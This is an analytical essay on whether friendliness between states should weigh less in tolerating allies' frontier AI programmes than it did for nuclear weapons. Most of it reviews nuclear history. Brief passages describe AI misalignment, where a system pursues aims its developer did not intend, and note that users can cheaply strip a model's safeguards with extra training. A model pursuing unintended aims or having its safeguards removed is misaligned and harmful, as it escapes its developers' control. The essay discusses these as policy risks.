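# The argument that owner friendliness matters less for frontier AI than for nuclear weapons

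## Nuclear accommodation, frontier AI and the argument in outline

Great powers have mostly tried to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but the United States eventually accepted British, French, Israeli, Indian and Pakistani arsenals. Nuclear accommodation is the decision to accept another state's nuclear weapons programme instead of forcing it to stop. A common explanation for these cases is that Washington did not expect these states to use their weapons against the United States.

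A similar decision is coming up over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of them, but several countries friendly to the United States want their own. Washington could accept these programmes because the countries are friends, as it eventually did with Britain's nuclear programme. The argument examined here is that owner friendliness should count for less with AI than it did with the bomb. Owner friendliness is the degree to which a state judging another state's programme can expect that it won't be used against them. A friendly government can promise never to fire a missile at its ally and keep the promise, but it has much less control over whether an AI system does what its developers intended or whether somebody copies it.

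Nobody seems to have made the whole argument in one place. Its parts come from nuclear historians, AI safety researchers and people who study the AI industry, and combining them takes some inference.

### Five tolerated nuclear programmes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire the bomb and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return it gets help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate about disarmament. Article I (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) forbids the five to transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever"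 or to help a state without them to make them, and it makes no exception for friends. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and France and China at first stayed out too. Carl Robichaud, who funds nuclear-policy work, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the treaty in its early years was like a picket fence, which signals a boundary without stopping anyone.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off the sharing of nuclear information, so Britain carried on alone and tested a weapon in 1952. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes the treaty of 3 July 1958 under which the two countries began to exchange nuclear defence information again. Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment notes in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (2026) that this cooperation still sustains Britain's nuclear submarines.

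France decided on a nuclear capability in the mid-1950s and tested in 1960, despite American opposition. Three US presidents refused to cooperate because they distrusted de Gaulle's foreign policy and feared that a French bomb would lead the two Germanys to want one. The Nixon administration secretly reversed the policy after 1969, as the documents in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* show. US law barred direct help, so American officials told French scientists whether their projects were heading in the right direction, which the officials called negative guidance. According to DefenceTalk, a defence news site that reported on the papers, Nixon had concluded that he could not stop the French programme and should use it as leverage.

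Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967 and has never confirmed it. The US tacitly accepted this to keep an important regional partner, according to *Friendly Proliferation*, a study of American expert opinion from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

India was not an American ally. After China's test of 1964, Washington had to weigh the danger of further proliferation against the difficulty of giving India a credible security guarantee. In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Exporting countries first reacted by tightening the rules and forming the group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Acceptance came later, with a US–India nuclear deal. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* distinguishes that deal sharply from the partnership with France.

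Dalton writes that during the 1980s the United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The programme later became a source of technology for bomb projects in North Korea, Iran and Libya. Some American officials now worry that the long-range missiles Pakistan is reportedly developing are meant to deter the United States.

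These cases gave rise to the term "friendly proliferation", which means an ally or partner acquiring nuclear weapons with the patron's permission, help or acquiescence. CSIS separates active help, as with France in the 1970s, from silent acquiescence, where the patron neither assists nor seriously objects. Support for the idea remains a minority position. Of the 42 American experts CSIS interviewed, 21 opposed it, although 19 said opinion had grown more favourable over the last five or ten years. Dalton firmly opposes it. Many specialists think the exceptions were a bad idea even for nuclear weapons, so a comparison with AI cannot treat the nuclear record as a settled success.

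### What a frontier AI programme consists of

An AI programme physically needs very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres with the electricity to run them. The developer uses the chips to train a model on data, much of it text and computer code. The model predicts the next piece of the data, and a program measures the error and adjusts a huge set of numbers inside the model to make the next prediction slightly better. This process repeats an enormous number of times. Further training on expert examples and practice tasks makes the model useful for answering questions and doing work. The final numbers inside the model are called its weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

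Deployment means running the weights on more chips so that people can use the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and modify.

A newcomer would probably find chips and money harder to get than data. According to the Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, most of the data behind frontier models is already public, and 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. In *The Moonshot*, an essay of June 2026, Leicht estimates that a programme run jointly by a group of allied countries would need roughly 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, and would cost about $500 billion in total over four years. He warns that his chip and data-centre figures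 could be off by a lot, and defends only the order of magnitude.

Very few countries can manage that. The United States and China control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a South Korean government count of notable models released in 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. The Korean models are good for the money spent on them but do not equal the best American or Chinese ones. Leicht judges that Mistral, the leading French developer, and the Canadian-German pairing of Cohere and Aleph Alpha have not come close to the frontier either. So in late 2026 the friendly entrant (an allied or partner country, or a firm based there, that develops its own frontier AI) is still mostly a prospect.

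The countries that want one are middle powers, states with substantial resources but without the computing power or firms of the United States or China. South Korea is paying domestic consortia to compete at building foundation models. Japan is backing Noetra, a venture with 44 corporate and institutional investors that is building models for robots and industry. The European Commission opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven very large AI computing sites. These efforts are small compared with Leicht's estimate. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 chips, under one per cent of his 3 million, though its chips are of a newer type.

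Part of the motive is fear of being cut off. In June 2026 the US government made the American developer Anthropic withdraw its best models from foreign users, then relented. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues take the episode as proof of how much other countries depend on Washington's whims. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* had already argued in February that middle powers would be more secure building their own models, but conceded that a single country probably could not afford to.

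### Risk that does not depend on the owner's intentions

Owner-independent risk is the risk that would remain if the owner's intentions towards others were known to be good. If American officials could read the mind of every leader in the friendly country and found nothing hostile, any risk they still had reason to worry about would be owner-independent.

Nuclear weapons have always carried some risks that don't depend on how friendly their owner is. Dalton considers what would happen if a US ally close to its enemies, such as South Korea, had a nuclear arsenal. Its leaders would have very little time to decide in a crisis, so they might authorise field commanders in advance to launch. That would raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch, however friendly the South Korean government was towards the United States. Dalton thinks the corresponding risks from Britain and France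 have stayed fairly low because neither is a front-line state.

The simplest example for AI is misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Suppose a company in a friendly country trains a powerful model for ordinary commercial use, and the model turns out to be misaligned. The government's goodwill would not correct the model. Robichaud makes a related point about inspection, arguing that separating military from peaceful uses is not the main problem with AI because safety researchers worry just as much about powerful, misaligned civilian systems.

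Owner-independent risk can still depend on the owner's competence, since a careful developer will have fewer accidents than a careless one. It does not include the risk that a friend later becomes an enemy, because that danger comes from a change in the owner's intentions. Dalton stresses that nuclear weapons probably last longer than friendships, and his evidence includes the Soviet Union, which helped China towards the bomb before the two fell out.

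### The argument

With these terms the argument goes as follows.

1. Nuclear accommodation rested mainly on trust that the owner would not use the weapon against its patron.
2. A larger part of the danger from frontier AI than of the danger from nuclear weapons is owner-independent.
3. Friendliness therefore leaves more of the danger in place when the technology is AI.
4. Accepting an AI entrant because it is friendly is therefore riskier than the nuclear precedents suggest.

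The historical claim about trust resembles a view in Responsible Statecraft's *Should Washington acquiesce to its allies developing nuclear weapons?* (2020), which contrasts American pressure on Iran and North Korea with the milder concern about Britain, France and Israel. American officials never considered breaking off relations with those friends or bombing them. The French papers fit the claim less well, since Nixon apparently gave in because he thought he could not win, and how much trust explains the other cases is disputable. If Washington accommodated its friends for reasons that had little to do with trust, the precedents are weak evidence of how much friendliness matters, for nuclear weapons or anything else.

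The claim about AI draws on observations that different writers have made for their own purposes, including Robichaud's on misaligned civilian systems. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that moving reactors, fuel and scientists across a border is fairly easy to notice, while almost nothing can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. They add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training. None of these writers tried to measure what fraction of the danger is owner-independent. It is hard to see how anyone could do so precisely, so the word "larger" rests on judgement.

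If both claims hold, the rest of the argument is close to arithmetic, but it is easy to read too much into the result. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a friendly owner removes nine-tenths of the danger that comes from the owner's intentions and none of the danger from other sources.

| Programme | Total danger | From owner's intentions | Owner-independent | Removed by friendliness | Left over |
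|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100 | 90 | 10 | 81 | 19 |
| AI, if less dangerous overall | 50 | 20 | 30 | 18 | 32 |
| AI, if more dangerous overall | 300 | 120 | 180 | 108 | 192 |

Friendliness removes 81 per cent of the nuclear danger and 36 per cent of the AI danger, whichever AI row one accepts. The premises establish only that this share is smaller for AI. The nuclear precedents mislead because someone who applied them to AI would expect about a fifth of the danger to remain, when nearly two-thirds would.

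A friendly owner can remove a smaller share of the danger than in the nuclear case but a larger amount. This happens in the bottom row, where friendliness removes 108 units, compared with 81 in the nuclear case. In the middle row it removes only 18. A person who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can therefore consistently say that friendliness deals with a smaller part of the problem and that it matters more than ever who the owner is. With these proportions, the danger that remains under a friendly owner would also be smaller than in the nuclear case if the AI programme carried less than about 30 units to begin with.

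A person could accept all four steps of the argument and still choose to tolerate friendly entrants, because the table does not settle whether to refuse them. That depends on what the entrant's AI would be good for, the downsides of trying to stop an ally, and whether the attempt would work. It also depends on how much of the danger that doesn't depend on the owner would exist anyway, given that American and Chinese companies are building similar systems. Dalton describes the nuclear version as a choice between tolerating the ally's weapons and imposing sanctions that could end the alliance.

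### Whether AI and nuclear weapons are comparable at all

Some writers reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons on which the argument depends. Among recent commentaries, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes their case most fully. It argues mainly that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy, whereas the politically important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. It also argues that AI has no ingredient that governments can ration as they ration plutonium and enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them in large quantities and competitors may learn to make them. It adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Klyman and Piliero also think the differences outweigh the similarities, but they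 are more willing to treat chips as a point of control.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She thinks critics of this kind miss much of the comparison's purpose, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI due to differences between the technologies. She mentions the release of trained weights as a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. The argument about owner friendliness is a comparison of this sort. It depends on differences between AI and the bomb, and it uses some of the critics' own observations as evidence, such as how easily software spreads.

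That reply does not fully answer the objection about general-purpose technology. The AI Frontiers commentary denies that AI is a weapon and compares it to electricity and combustion engines, whose value also grew gradually. If that is right, the total danger in the table may be low, and other states may not need to decide whether to tolerate a friendly country's AI programme. The commentary allows one exception, which is that a future superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage. That would make AI more like the bomb in that respect, but the commentary regards the concept of superintelligence as ambiguous and unproven.

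## What friendliness told a great power about a nuclear programme

The argument's first premise is that great powers accommodated nuclear programmes mainly because they trusted the owners not to use the weapons against them. The political scientist Alexander Wendt gave the best-known illustration in *Constructing International Politics* (1995). He wrote that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are its friends and the North Koreans are not. He was replying to John Mearsheimer, who explained what states do mostly by how much military power each has. American officials do not consider the British arsenal a hundred times more dangerous than the North Korean one, as a count of warheads alone would imply.

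So the threat an arsenal poses to a country depends on that country's relations with the owner, which can outweigh a very large difference in the number of weapons. Wendt needed only this claim, which is narrower than the premise. He compared threats to the United States, which leaves open how the British weapons look from Moscow. He also made no claim about why Washington tolerated the British bomb. American officials could have thought the threat small and still disliked the programme, or they could have tolerated it for a different reason.

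The comparison also applies only to danger that comes from the owner's intentions. If every warhead carried the same small chance of accident or theft, 500 British warheads would pose a hundred times as much of that danger as five North Korean ones, and Britain's friendliness would not reduce it. Britain probably guards its warheads better than North Korea does, but that is due to its competence, which another friendly country might lack.

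"Friend" in Wendt's example therefore stands for several beliefs that an American official might hold about Britain. At least four of them bear on a weapons programme:

1. **Present intentions.** The owner does not want to attack or coerce the state that is judging it.
2. **Duration.** Those intentions will last about as long as the weapons do.
3. **Influence.** The patron can affect what the owner builds and when it would use it.
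4. **Safekeeping.** The owner can prevent accidents, theft and resale.

Washington could have been reassured by an ally's present intentions, the likelihood that they would last, its own influence over the ally, or the ally's careful handling of its weapons. Britain does well on all of these, so the British example cannot show which one mattered. The argument's premise is about present intentions and assumes they will last for some time. If Washington relied on its influence or on the ally's careful handling, then "trust in the owner" misdescribes what happened.

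### Israel in 1969

The American reasoning is easiest to follow in the case of Israel. On 19 July 1969 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, sent the president a now-declassified memorandum on how to respond to Israel's nuclear programme. Kissinger showed very little trust in the Israelis. He wrote that they had persistently deceived the United States about the programme, and he mentioned circumstantial evidence that they had illegally obtained some of their nuclear material from America. He thought Israel more likely than almost any other country to use its weapons, because its survival was under real threat.

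He did not discuss an Israeli attack on the United States, presumably because the idea was absurd. Israel therefore passed the test of present intentions in the narrow sense that the premise needs. But everyone already knew that, and it did not settle what to do.

Kissinger spent much more of the memorandum on leverage. Israel was waiting for American Phantom fighters, and the administration could hold them back until Israel gave assurances about the bomb. He expected Nixon to come under enormous political pressure at home if the administration did this and the Israelis made the dispute public. He suggested that the United States would ideally keep Israel from having the bomb at all, but that its minimum aim might be to keep Israeli possession from becoming an established international fact. Open knowledge of the bomb might prompt the Soviet Union to offer the Arab states a nuclear guarantee.

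Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that September. No American record of their private conversation is public, but Washington afterwards stopped pressing Israel, and Israel kept quiet about its nuclear capability. Bell et al. (2023) write in *The End of Inhibition?* that elsewhere, too, when the United States failed to stop a programme, it tried to limit the arsenal's growth or keep it opaque.

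The political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro compared American policy towards Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush. According to the Wilson Center's *Defending Frenemies*, he found that every administration cared most about containing Soviet influence. On that account, Israel's value against the Soviet Union and the damage a public fight with Israel would do helped the Israeli programme more than any belief that Israel would handle the bomb well.

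### India from 2005 to 2008

With India, American officials did talk about character. In a joint statement with Manmohan Singh, the Indian prime minister, on 18 July 2005, George W. Bush called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" and said it should enjoy the same benefits as other such states. The main evidence for "responsible" was that India had not passed its technology on. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* contrasted India with Pakistan, which had spread nuclear technology. Heritage is a conservative think tank and was not speaking for the government, but officials defending the deal made much the same case to Congress.

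Congress set out its conditions for nuclear trade with India in the Hyde Act of December 2006, which cleared the way for that trade. It held that nuclear trade with a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could serve American interests if the country had behaved responsibly with nuclear and missile technology, had an uninterrupted democracy and followed a foreign policy in line with America's. Congress also wanted help with problems such as Iran. These conditions touch on all four judgements. The record on technology is evidence about safekeeping, and the foreign policy is evidence about intentions. A stable democracy gives some reason to think those intentions will last, and help with Iran would be a sign of American influence. Congress did not rely on its good opinion of India, and provided that the exemption allowing the trade would end if India tested another weapon.

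India's record was also less clean than Bush's phrase implied. Dalton points out that India broke its commitments in 1974 by setting off a nuclear explosion with technology and material that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. American influence turned out to be limited. *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide*, the Arms Control Association's review of Dinshaw Mistry's book on the negotiations, finds it convincing that Singh had no room at home for further concessions on American proliferation concerns. His nuclear bureaucracy and the opposition pressed him from one side, and his anti-American coalition partners pressed him from the other.

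By 2005 India had openly possessed nuclear weapons for seven years, and nobody was seriously proposing to disarm it. Washington was deciding how favourably to treat a country that already had an arsenal. India's good record of safekeeping helped its case, but that is weak evidence that the same record would have persuaded Washington to let the programme go ahead.

### Kroenig's test of force against friendship

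In *Force or Friendship?* (2014), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig tested something close to the premise that an owner's friendliness matters for nuclear weapons. He compared two theories with evidence of how great powers responded to other states' nuclear programmes between 1945 and 2000. Political relationship theory holds that states oppose their enemies' programmes and worry less when friends get the bomb. Power-projection theory holds that states oppose the bomb in countries where they could otherwise use military force, but resist less, and may even help, where they could not use force anyway. Kroenig found some support for both theories, but power-projection theory did significantly better.

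The reasoning behind the winning theory goes back to an earlier paper. In *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, Kroenig (2009) argued that a new arsenal mostly harms states that could have sent an army into the new nuclear country, because it takes that option away. A state that never had the option loses little and may gain, since the arsenal also constrains stronger powers. *Military Doctrine and Power Projection*, a chapter in a book on responses to proliferation, reports that Kroenig counts a state as having this option only if it can fight a full-scale ground war on the other's territory, not just bomb it.

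This result is awkward for the premise, which is roughly political relationship theory applied to accommodation. The two theories agree about many cases. For example, both predict that a great power will oppose a nuclear programme in an enemy state within easy military reach. Friends within reach are more informative, because the great power should accept the programme if friendship matters and oppose it if military reach matters. The following table sorts a few such pairs by hand and does not use Kroenig's own coding.

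| Patron and friend | Could the patron invade? | What the patron did | Theory it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China, until 1959 | Yes | Helped | Political relationship |
| United States and Britain, from 1958 | Probably | Helped | Political relationship |
| United States and West Germany, 1960s | Yes | Pressed it to stop | Power projection |
| United States and Taiwan or South Korea, 1970s | Yes | Pressed them to stop | Power projection |
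| France and Israel, 1950s and 1960s | Disputed | Helped | Depends on the answer |

*The Reputation for Restraint* (Bélanger 2018), a doctoral thesis on American nonproliferation choices, lists the cases where patrons helped as evidence that states do not always put their military freedom of action first. France's help to Israel can count for or against Kroenig's theory, depending on how it is coded. Bélanger counts it against, on the view that France could project power over Israel. The historian Alex Wellerstein, reviewing Kroenig's earlier book on nuclear assistance, thought the archives supported Kroenig. France saw Egypt as a direct threat, and a nuclear Israel would complicate Egypt's plans. If France could not have fought a ground war in Israel, which seems likely by Kroenig's own definition, his theory predicts French help.

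It is also hard to keep the two theories apart. The United States lost nothing it valued when Britain became impossible to invade, because it had no wish to invade Britain. Military freedom of action is valuable only against countries a state might one day want to coerce, and which countries those are depends on its relationships with them. One could reply on Kroenig's behalf that relationships change and that an ally's military dependence is useful even if nobody ever threatens the ally. Both points are fair, but they make friendship relevant again, the first through how long it is expected to last and the second through influence over the ally. Friendship and military reach also tend to occur together, because many of the places where American troops could fight most easily are allied countries that already host them.

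China's bomb is harder to explain on this premise. Bélanger describes planning for a preventive attack under both Kennedy and Johnson, yet the United States let China test in 1964 and then accepted the result. Mao Zedong's government was an enemy that Washington did not trust, so China's size and distance explain American acceptance better than trust does.

Bélanger's own finding supports the premise more. He argues that the United States reserves preventive attacks for adversaries because it does not see allies as an existential threat. On this account, friendliness affects how far Washington will go against a programme, but Washington can still oppose it by other means.

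### Friends whom Washington tried to stop

The United States often opposed its allies' nuclear programmes. Bélanger describes it as fairly lenient with allies in the 1950s and 1960s, and dates the change to the report of the Gilpatric Committee. President Johnson set up the committee, under the former deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric, after China's nuclear test in October 1964. It reported the following January that new nuclear forces would add instability and eventually threaten the United States directly, even in the hands of countries that were "currently friendly". The committee clearly did not expect the friendships to last as long as the weapons. It also warned that as more countries got the bomb, American influence would shrink and the United States would feel strong pressure to retreat into isolation to avoid being drawn into a nuclear war. Both could happen even if the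 countries with new weapons stayed friendly.

Some officials in the mid-1960s wanted to make exceptions to nonproliferation for selected friends. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued against this in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1965. As Dalton quotes him, Foster thought such "limited" proliferation rested on two assumptions that were each implausible and inconsistent with each other: that the United States could choose who got the bomb, and that a country with commitments all over the world could stay out of a conflict serious enough for nuclear weapons to matter. CSIS also credits him with the paradox that a patron's leverage over an ally declines just as the ally becomes more dangerous, because an ally with its own deterrent needs the patron less. Foster was willing to accept "rather large costs" to prevent proliferation, though he admitted that prevention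 might fail.

Later policy followed this line fairly closely. Dalton lists West Germany, Italy, Australia, South Korea and Japan as allies whose nuclear ambitions Washington contained, and Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan as countries outside its formal alliances that gave theirs up. Gene Gerzhoy's article on West Germany, reviewed by Miller (2016) in *Article Review 50*, attributes the outcome there to American coercion. According to CSIS, Washington also agreed to share sensitive technology with Bonn to avoid alienating a front-line partner. Congress eventually wrote the policy into law. Legislation including the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994 automatically imposes sanctions on any state, allied or not, that breaks nuclear safeguards or tests a device.

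Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, colluded against further nuclear proliferation, according to a roundtable introduction from H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of diplomatic historians and security scholars. They did it partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly so that neither could exploit the other's restraint. The two superpowers would hardly have needed such an arrangement if each had been content to let trusted friends pursue nuclear weapons.

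These cases show why existing arsenals alone can't establish whether friendliness led Washington to accommodate a nuclear programme. Britain, France and Israel have nuclear weapons and were on good terms with Washington. West Germany and Japan were also on good terms with Washington, but they have no nuclear weapons. Any test of whether friendliness produced accommodation has to include the friends who were stopped.

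The two groups may differ less in their friendliness than in how much they depended on the United States and how far their programmes had got. Paul van Hooft's (2020) review of Alexander Lanoszka's book *Atomic Assurance* lists its five propositions about allies and the bomb. Among them are that American coercion mattered less than people assume, that an ally's economic or technological dependence did help to halt programmes, and that it was easier to deter an ally from starting a programme than to end one already under way. The H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable likewise highlights that Washington acted differently before and after a state had a nuclear capability. France and Israel were past the point where any pressure Nixon was willing to apply was likely to work. Julian Schofield, whose research Bélanger reports, found that the United States preferred to give nuclear help to states it thought it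 could control and make dependent, which implies that influence mattered more than goodwill.

Four of the American experts in the 2026 CSIS study advised that an ally that really wanted the bomb should build it without asking permission, since Washington would probably refuse, and then present the finished weapon, which the United States would have to tolerate.

### Dalton's case against nuclear-armed friends

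Dalton's 2026 article updates Foster's objection, starting with entanglement. If Japan had nuclear weapons and fought China or Russia over disputed territory, Tokyo would still expect American help. Beijing or Moscow would expect America to give it, and so would plan strikes on American forces in the region and perhaps on the United States itself. If Washington announced that it was staying out, it would probably end the alliance and could still suffer reprisals. On this view, the ally's arsenal makes nuclear crises more frequent and leaves the patron with less control over them, rather than relieving it of risk.

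Dalton also expects some nuclear-armed allies to take more risks. In 1956 Britain, by then a nuclear power, invaded Egypt with France and Israel over strong American objections. The Soviet Union responded with a nuclear threat, and Washington had to use economic pressure to get its friends to withdraw. Dalton's recent example is from 2024, when South Korea's then president, Yoon Suk-yeol, sent drones over Pyongyang to try to provoke a North Korean response that would let him declare martial law. A conflict could have involved the American troops stationed in South Korea, and Dalton thinks the episode would have been even worse if the South had been nuclear-armed.

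His point that the weapons may outlast the friendship is probably the strongest, and the break between the Soviet Union and China shows how badly a friendship can end. The Soviet Union helped China build its nuclear programme until 1959, and China tested its first bomb five years later. In 1969 the two armies fought on their shared border, and that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear installations.

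Allies that want nuclear weapons may also be unusually likely to drift away. Dalton notes that an ally may seek them because it wants to depend less on Washington, and several of the CSIS interviewees worried about the same thing. If fear of abandonment drives the programme, the programme is evidence that the friendship is under strain, and the patron would be relying on the goodwill of an ally that had begun planning to manage without it.

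Dalton also does not think the United States could limit the bomb to the friends it chose. If Washington let Germany have it, Poland might want it next, and Russia and China could start arming friends of their own. The same worry appears in the debate about Japan. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) observe that if South Korea changed its nuclear status, Japan would be the only major power in a dangerous neighbourhood without the bomb. Both countries could remain loyal American allies throughout.

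### The arguments for letting allies have the bomb

CSIS traces support for allied arsenals to Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter, strategists who had to think through the new British and French forces in the 1950s. An adversary has to be more cautious when an alliance has more than one independent nuclear command, because it cannot be sure how each will respond.

Kenneth Waltz went much further in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that the bomb forces leaders to behave rationally, because any large war between nuclear states could destroy both, so more nuclear states might mean fewer big wars. Bélanger describes the usual reply, that deterrence would have to work every time and that no strategy does. Waltz's argument, which he later applied to Iran, matters for the premise because it does not rely on friendliness. A government that accommodated nuclear programmes on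 his grounds would be trusting the weapon's deterrent effect, and the owner's attitude would hardly matter.

Elbridge Colby had different reasons. In the 2010s, he argued that the balance of power against China must sometimes come before nonproliferation. He was replying to David Santoro of the Pacific Forum, who thought Washington could neither manage nor quietly tolerate Japanese or South Korean arsenals. Doug Bandow of the Cato Institute saw allied weapons as a way to reduce the burden on the American military, and Robert Kelly has argued that South Korea's own bomb may be its best remaining answer to the North. Dalton lists the benefits such writers hope for: more credible deterrence, less American exposure to minor regional wars, and more attention for China.

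These writers implicitly rely on Wendt's point, since they assume the ally will not turn on the United States. But they recommend tolerance because of what the ally's weapons would do to another country. Colby would have no reason to want a friendly country armed if it shared no enemy with the United States. Dalton's objections do not entirely refute this case, because a reader could accept his account of the risks and still think China's military growth is more dangerous. Colby has since changed his public position. As under secretary of defense for policy, he said the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation, with Europe particularly in mind.

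Astrid Chevreuil's interviews for CSIS, held between December 2025 and March 2026, give some idea of where American specialists now stand. She asked 42 experts how people in their circles viewed friendly proliferation. She classed 21 answers as negative, 15 as mixed or trending positive and four as explicitly positive, and two people said that nobody they knew discussed it. Because she asked about their circles, an expert who strongly opposed the idea could still report that it was gaining ground. Chevreuil calls the 21 a majority, although they are exactly half. She doesn't claim that the sample is representative. Thirty of the 42 specialise in nonproliferation and deterrence, and she found that deeper nuclear expertise went with more opposition, so a group with more regional specialists might have answered differently.

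The opponents' reasons are more informative than their number, because all of them could apply to an ally whose goodwill nobody doubted. They cited accidents and miscalculation, American loss of control over escalation, chains of proliferation and the collapse of the treaty. At least five interviewees also said that the second Trump administration was holding Taiwan, Ukraine and the Baltic states to stricter nuclear limits than other partners, because any move towards the bomb there could bring rapid escalation. They attributed the stricter limits to those countries' location and did not suggest that Washington trusted them less.

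### How much of the premise survives

The premise is too strong as stated. The United States stopped several countries it trusted, tolerated a Chinese bomb it had every reason to fear, and let Israel's programme continue while believing that the Israelis had lied about it. Across the longer record that Kroenig examined, military reach explains great-power policy better than friendship does. The drawbacks of stopping a programme and the usefulness of the partner seem to have decided most of the cases in which Washington gave in.

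A weaker version of the claim is defensible. A great power that did not expect the owner to attack it was less willing to use force or break off relations over the programme, and it sometimes went on to help. Not expecting an attack made accommodation easier but was not usually the reason for it. Of the four judgements, allies mostly took the one about present intentions for granted and argued over those about duration and influence. The fourth, safekeeping, became prominent in the case of India, once it had the bomb.

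This weakens the historical side of the argument about AI, because nobody can tell from the nuclear cases how much weight governments gave to trust. It also weakens any defence of a friendly country's AI programme on the grounds that Washington trusted Britain and France with the bomb. The claim that friendliness removes less of the danger from AI than from nuclear weapons does not depend on why Nixon or Bush gave way, because it is about where the danger comes from.

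Even a well-meaning nuclear ally would create risks of entanglement and chains of further proliferation, which already worried Gilpatric and Foster in 1965. The part of nuclear danger that does not depend on the owner was therefore never negligible, and may well be larger than the one-tenth assumed in the earlier illustration. The argument holds only if the corresponding part for AI is larger still.

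## Accidents and misalignment under a friendly owner

Accidents are the plainest kind of risk that does not depend on who the owner is, and some of the best-documented nuclear accidents involved American weapons in countries friendly to the United States. On 17 January 1966, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling near the Spanish village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs exploded on impact with the ground and scattered plutonium over about two square kilometres. A third bomb landed largely intact, and the US Navy recovered the fourth from the sea in April. Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a summary for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, records that about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants went to the United States for storage. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near the American air base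 at Thule in Greenland, which is Danish territory. Fire destroyed its four bombs, and radioactive debris spread over the ice.

The Spanish government worried about another accident with American nuclear weapons, though neither Spain nor Denmark had any reason to think that the United States would bomb them. Unredacted's *Nuclear weapons accidents simply a fact of life* (2013), which introduces a declassified State Department history, says that Spain refused to let nuclear-armed aircraft fly over its territory again. Denmark insisted that Washington consult it before flying nuclear weapons over Greenland or storing them there. American diplomats resisted these restrictions but had to accept them.

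American assurances to allies had also been too optimistic. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower and his most senior military officer told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that American weapons were very safe. According to the National Security Archive, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission soon objected that this did not apply to the sealed-pit weapons about to enter service. These keep the nuclear core permanently inside the bomb, whereas crews had carried the core of many older weapons separately. He warned that if a crash set off the conventional explosive in a sealed-pit weapon, it would scatter plutonium, as happened at Palomares.

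### Why the nuclear accidents stayed local

Reese lists 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused even a partial nuclear explosion, and only those at Palomares and Thule spread nuclear material widely. This was partly luck, but there was also a physical reason.

In the weapons Reese describes, conventional explosive surrounds the nuclear material. Detonators all over the explosive's surface have to fire at the same moment so that the shock wave squeezes the material evenly until it can sustain a chain reaction. If a fire or a crash sets off the explosive at a single point, the shock wave blows the device apart. That can scatter plutonium but should not produce a nuclear explosion.

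Designers later added strong links and weak links. A strong link is a switch that stays open until it receives a signal that the weapon system can send only when a human operator intends it to. A weak link is a part the detonators need, and engineers design it to fail early in a fire or a lightning strike. Heat intense enough to force the strong link closed should therefore already have disabled the weapon. Other devices respond only to conditions unique to a real launch, such as the long acceleration from a rocket motor.

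Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has less faith in such precautions. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched formerly classified archives and found close calls that the public had never heard about. He was testing high reliability theory, a more hopeful view whose supporters believe, in his words, that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

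Sagan's conference summary *Limits of safety* (1995) explains why he doubted that nuclear weapons accidents could be reliably prevented. Extra safety devices make a system more complicated and may all fail from the same hidden cause. The system's parts depend on each other so closely that one failure quickly leads to more. The people who run the weapons have their own interests to protect, which makes them slow to learn from accidents.

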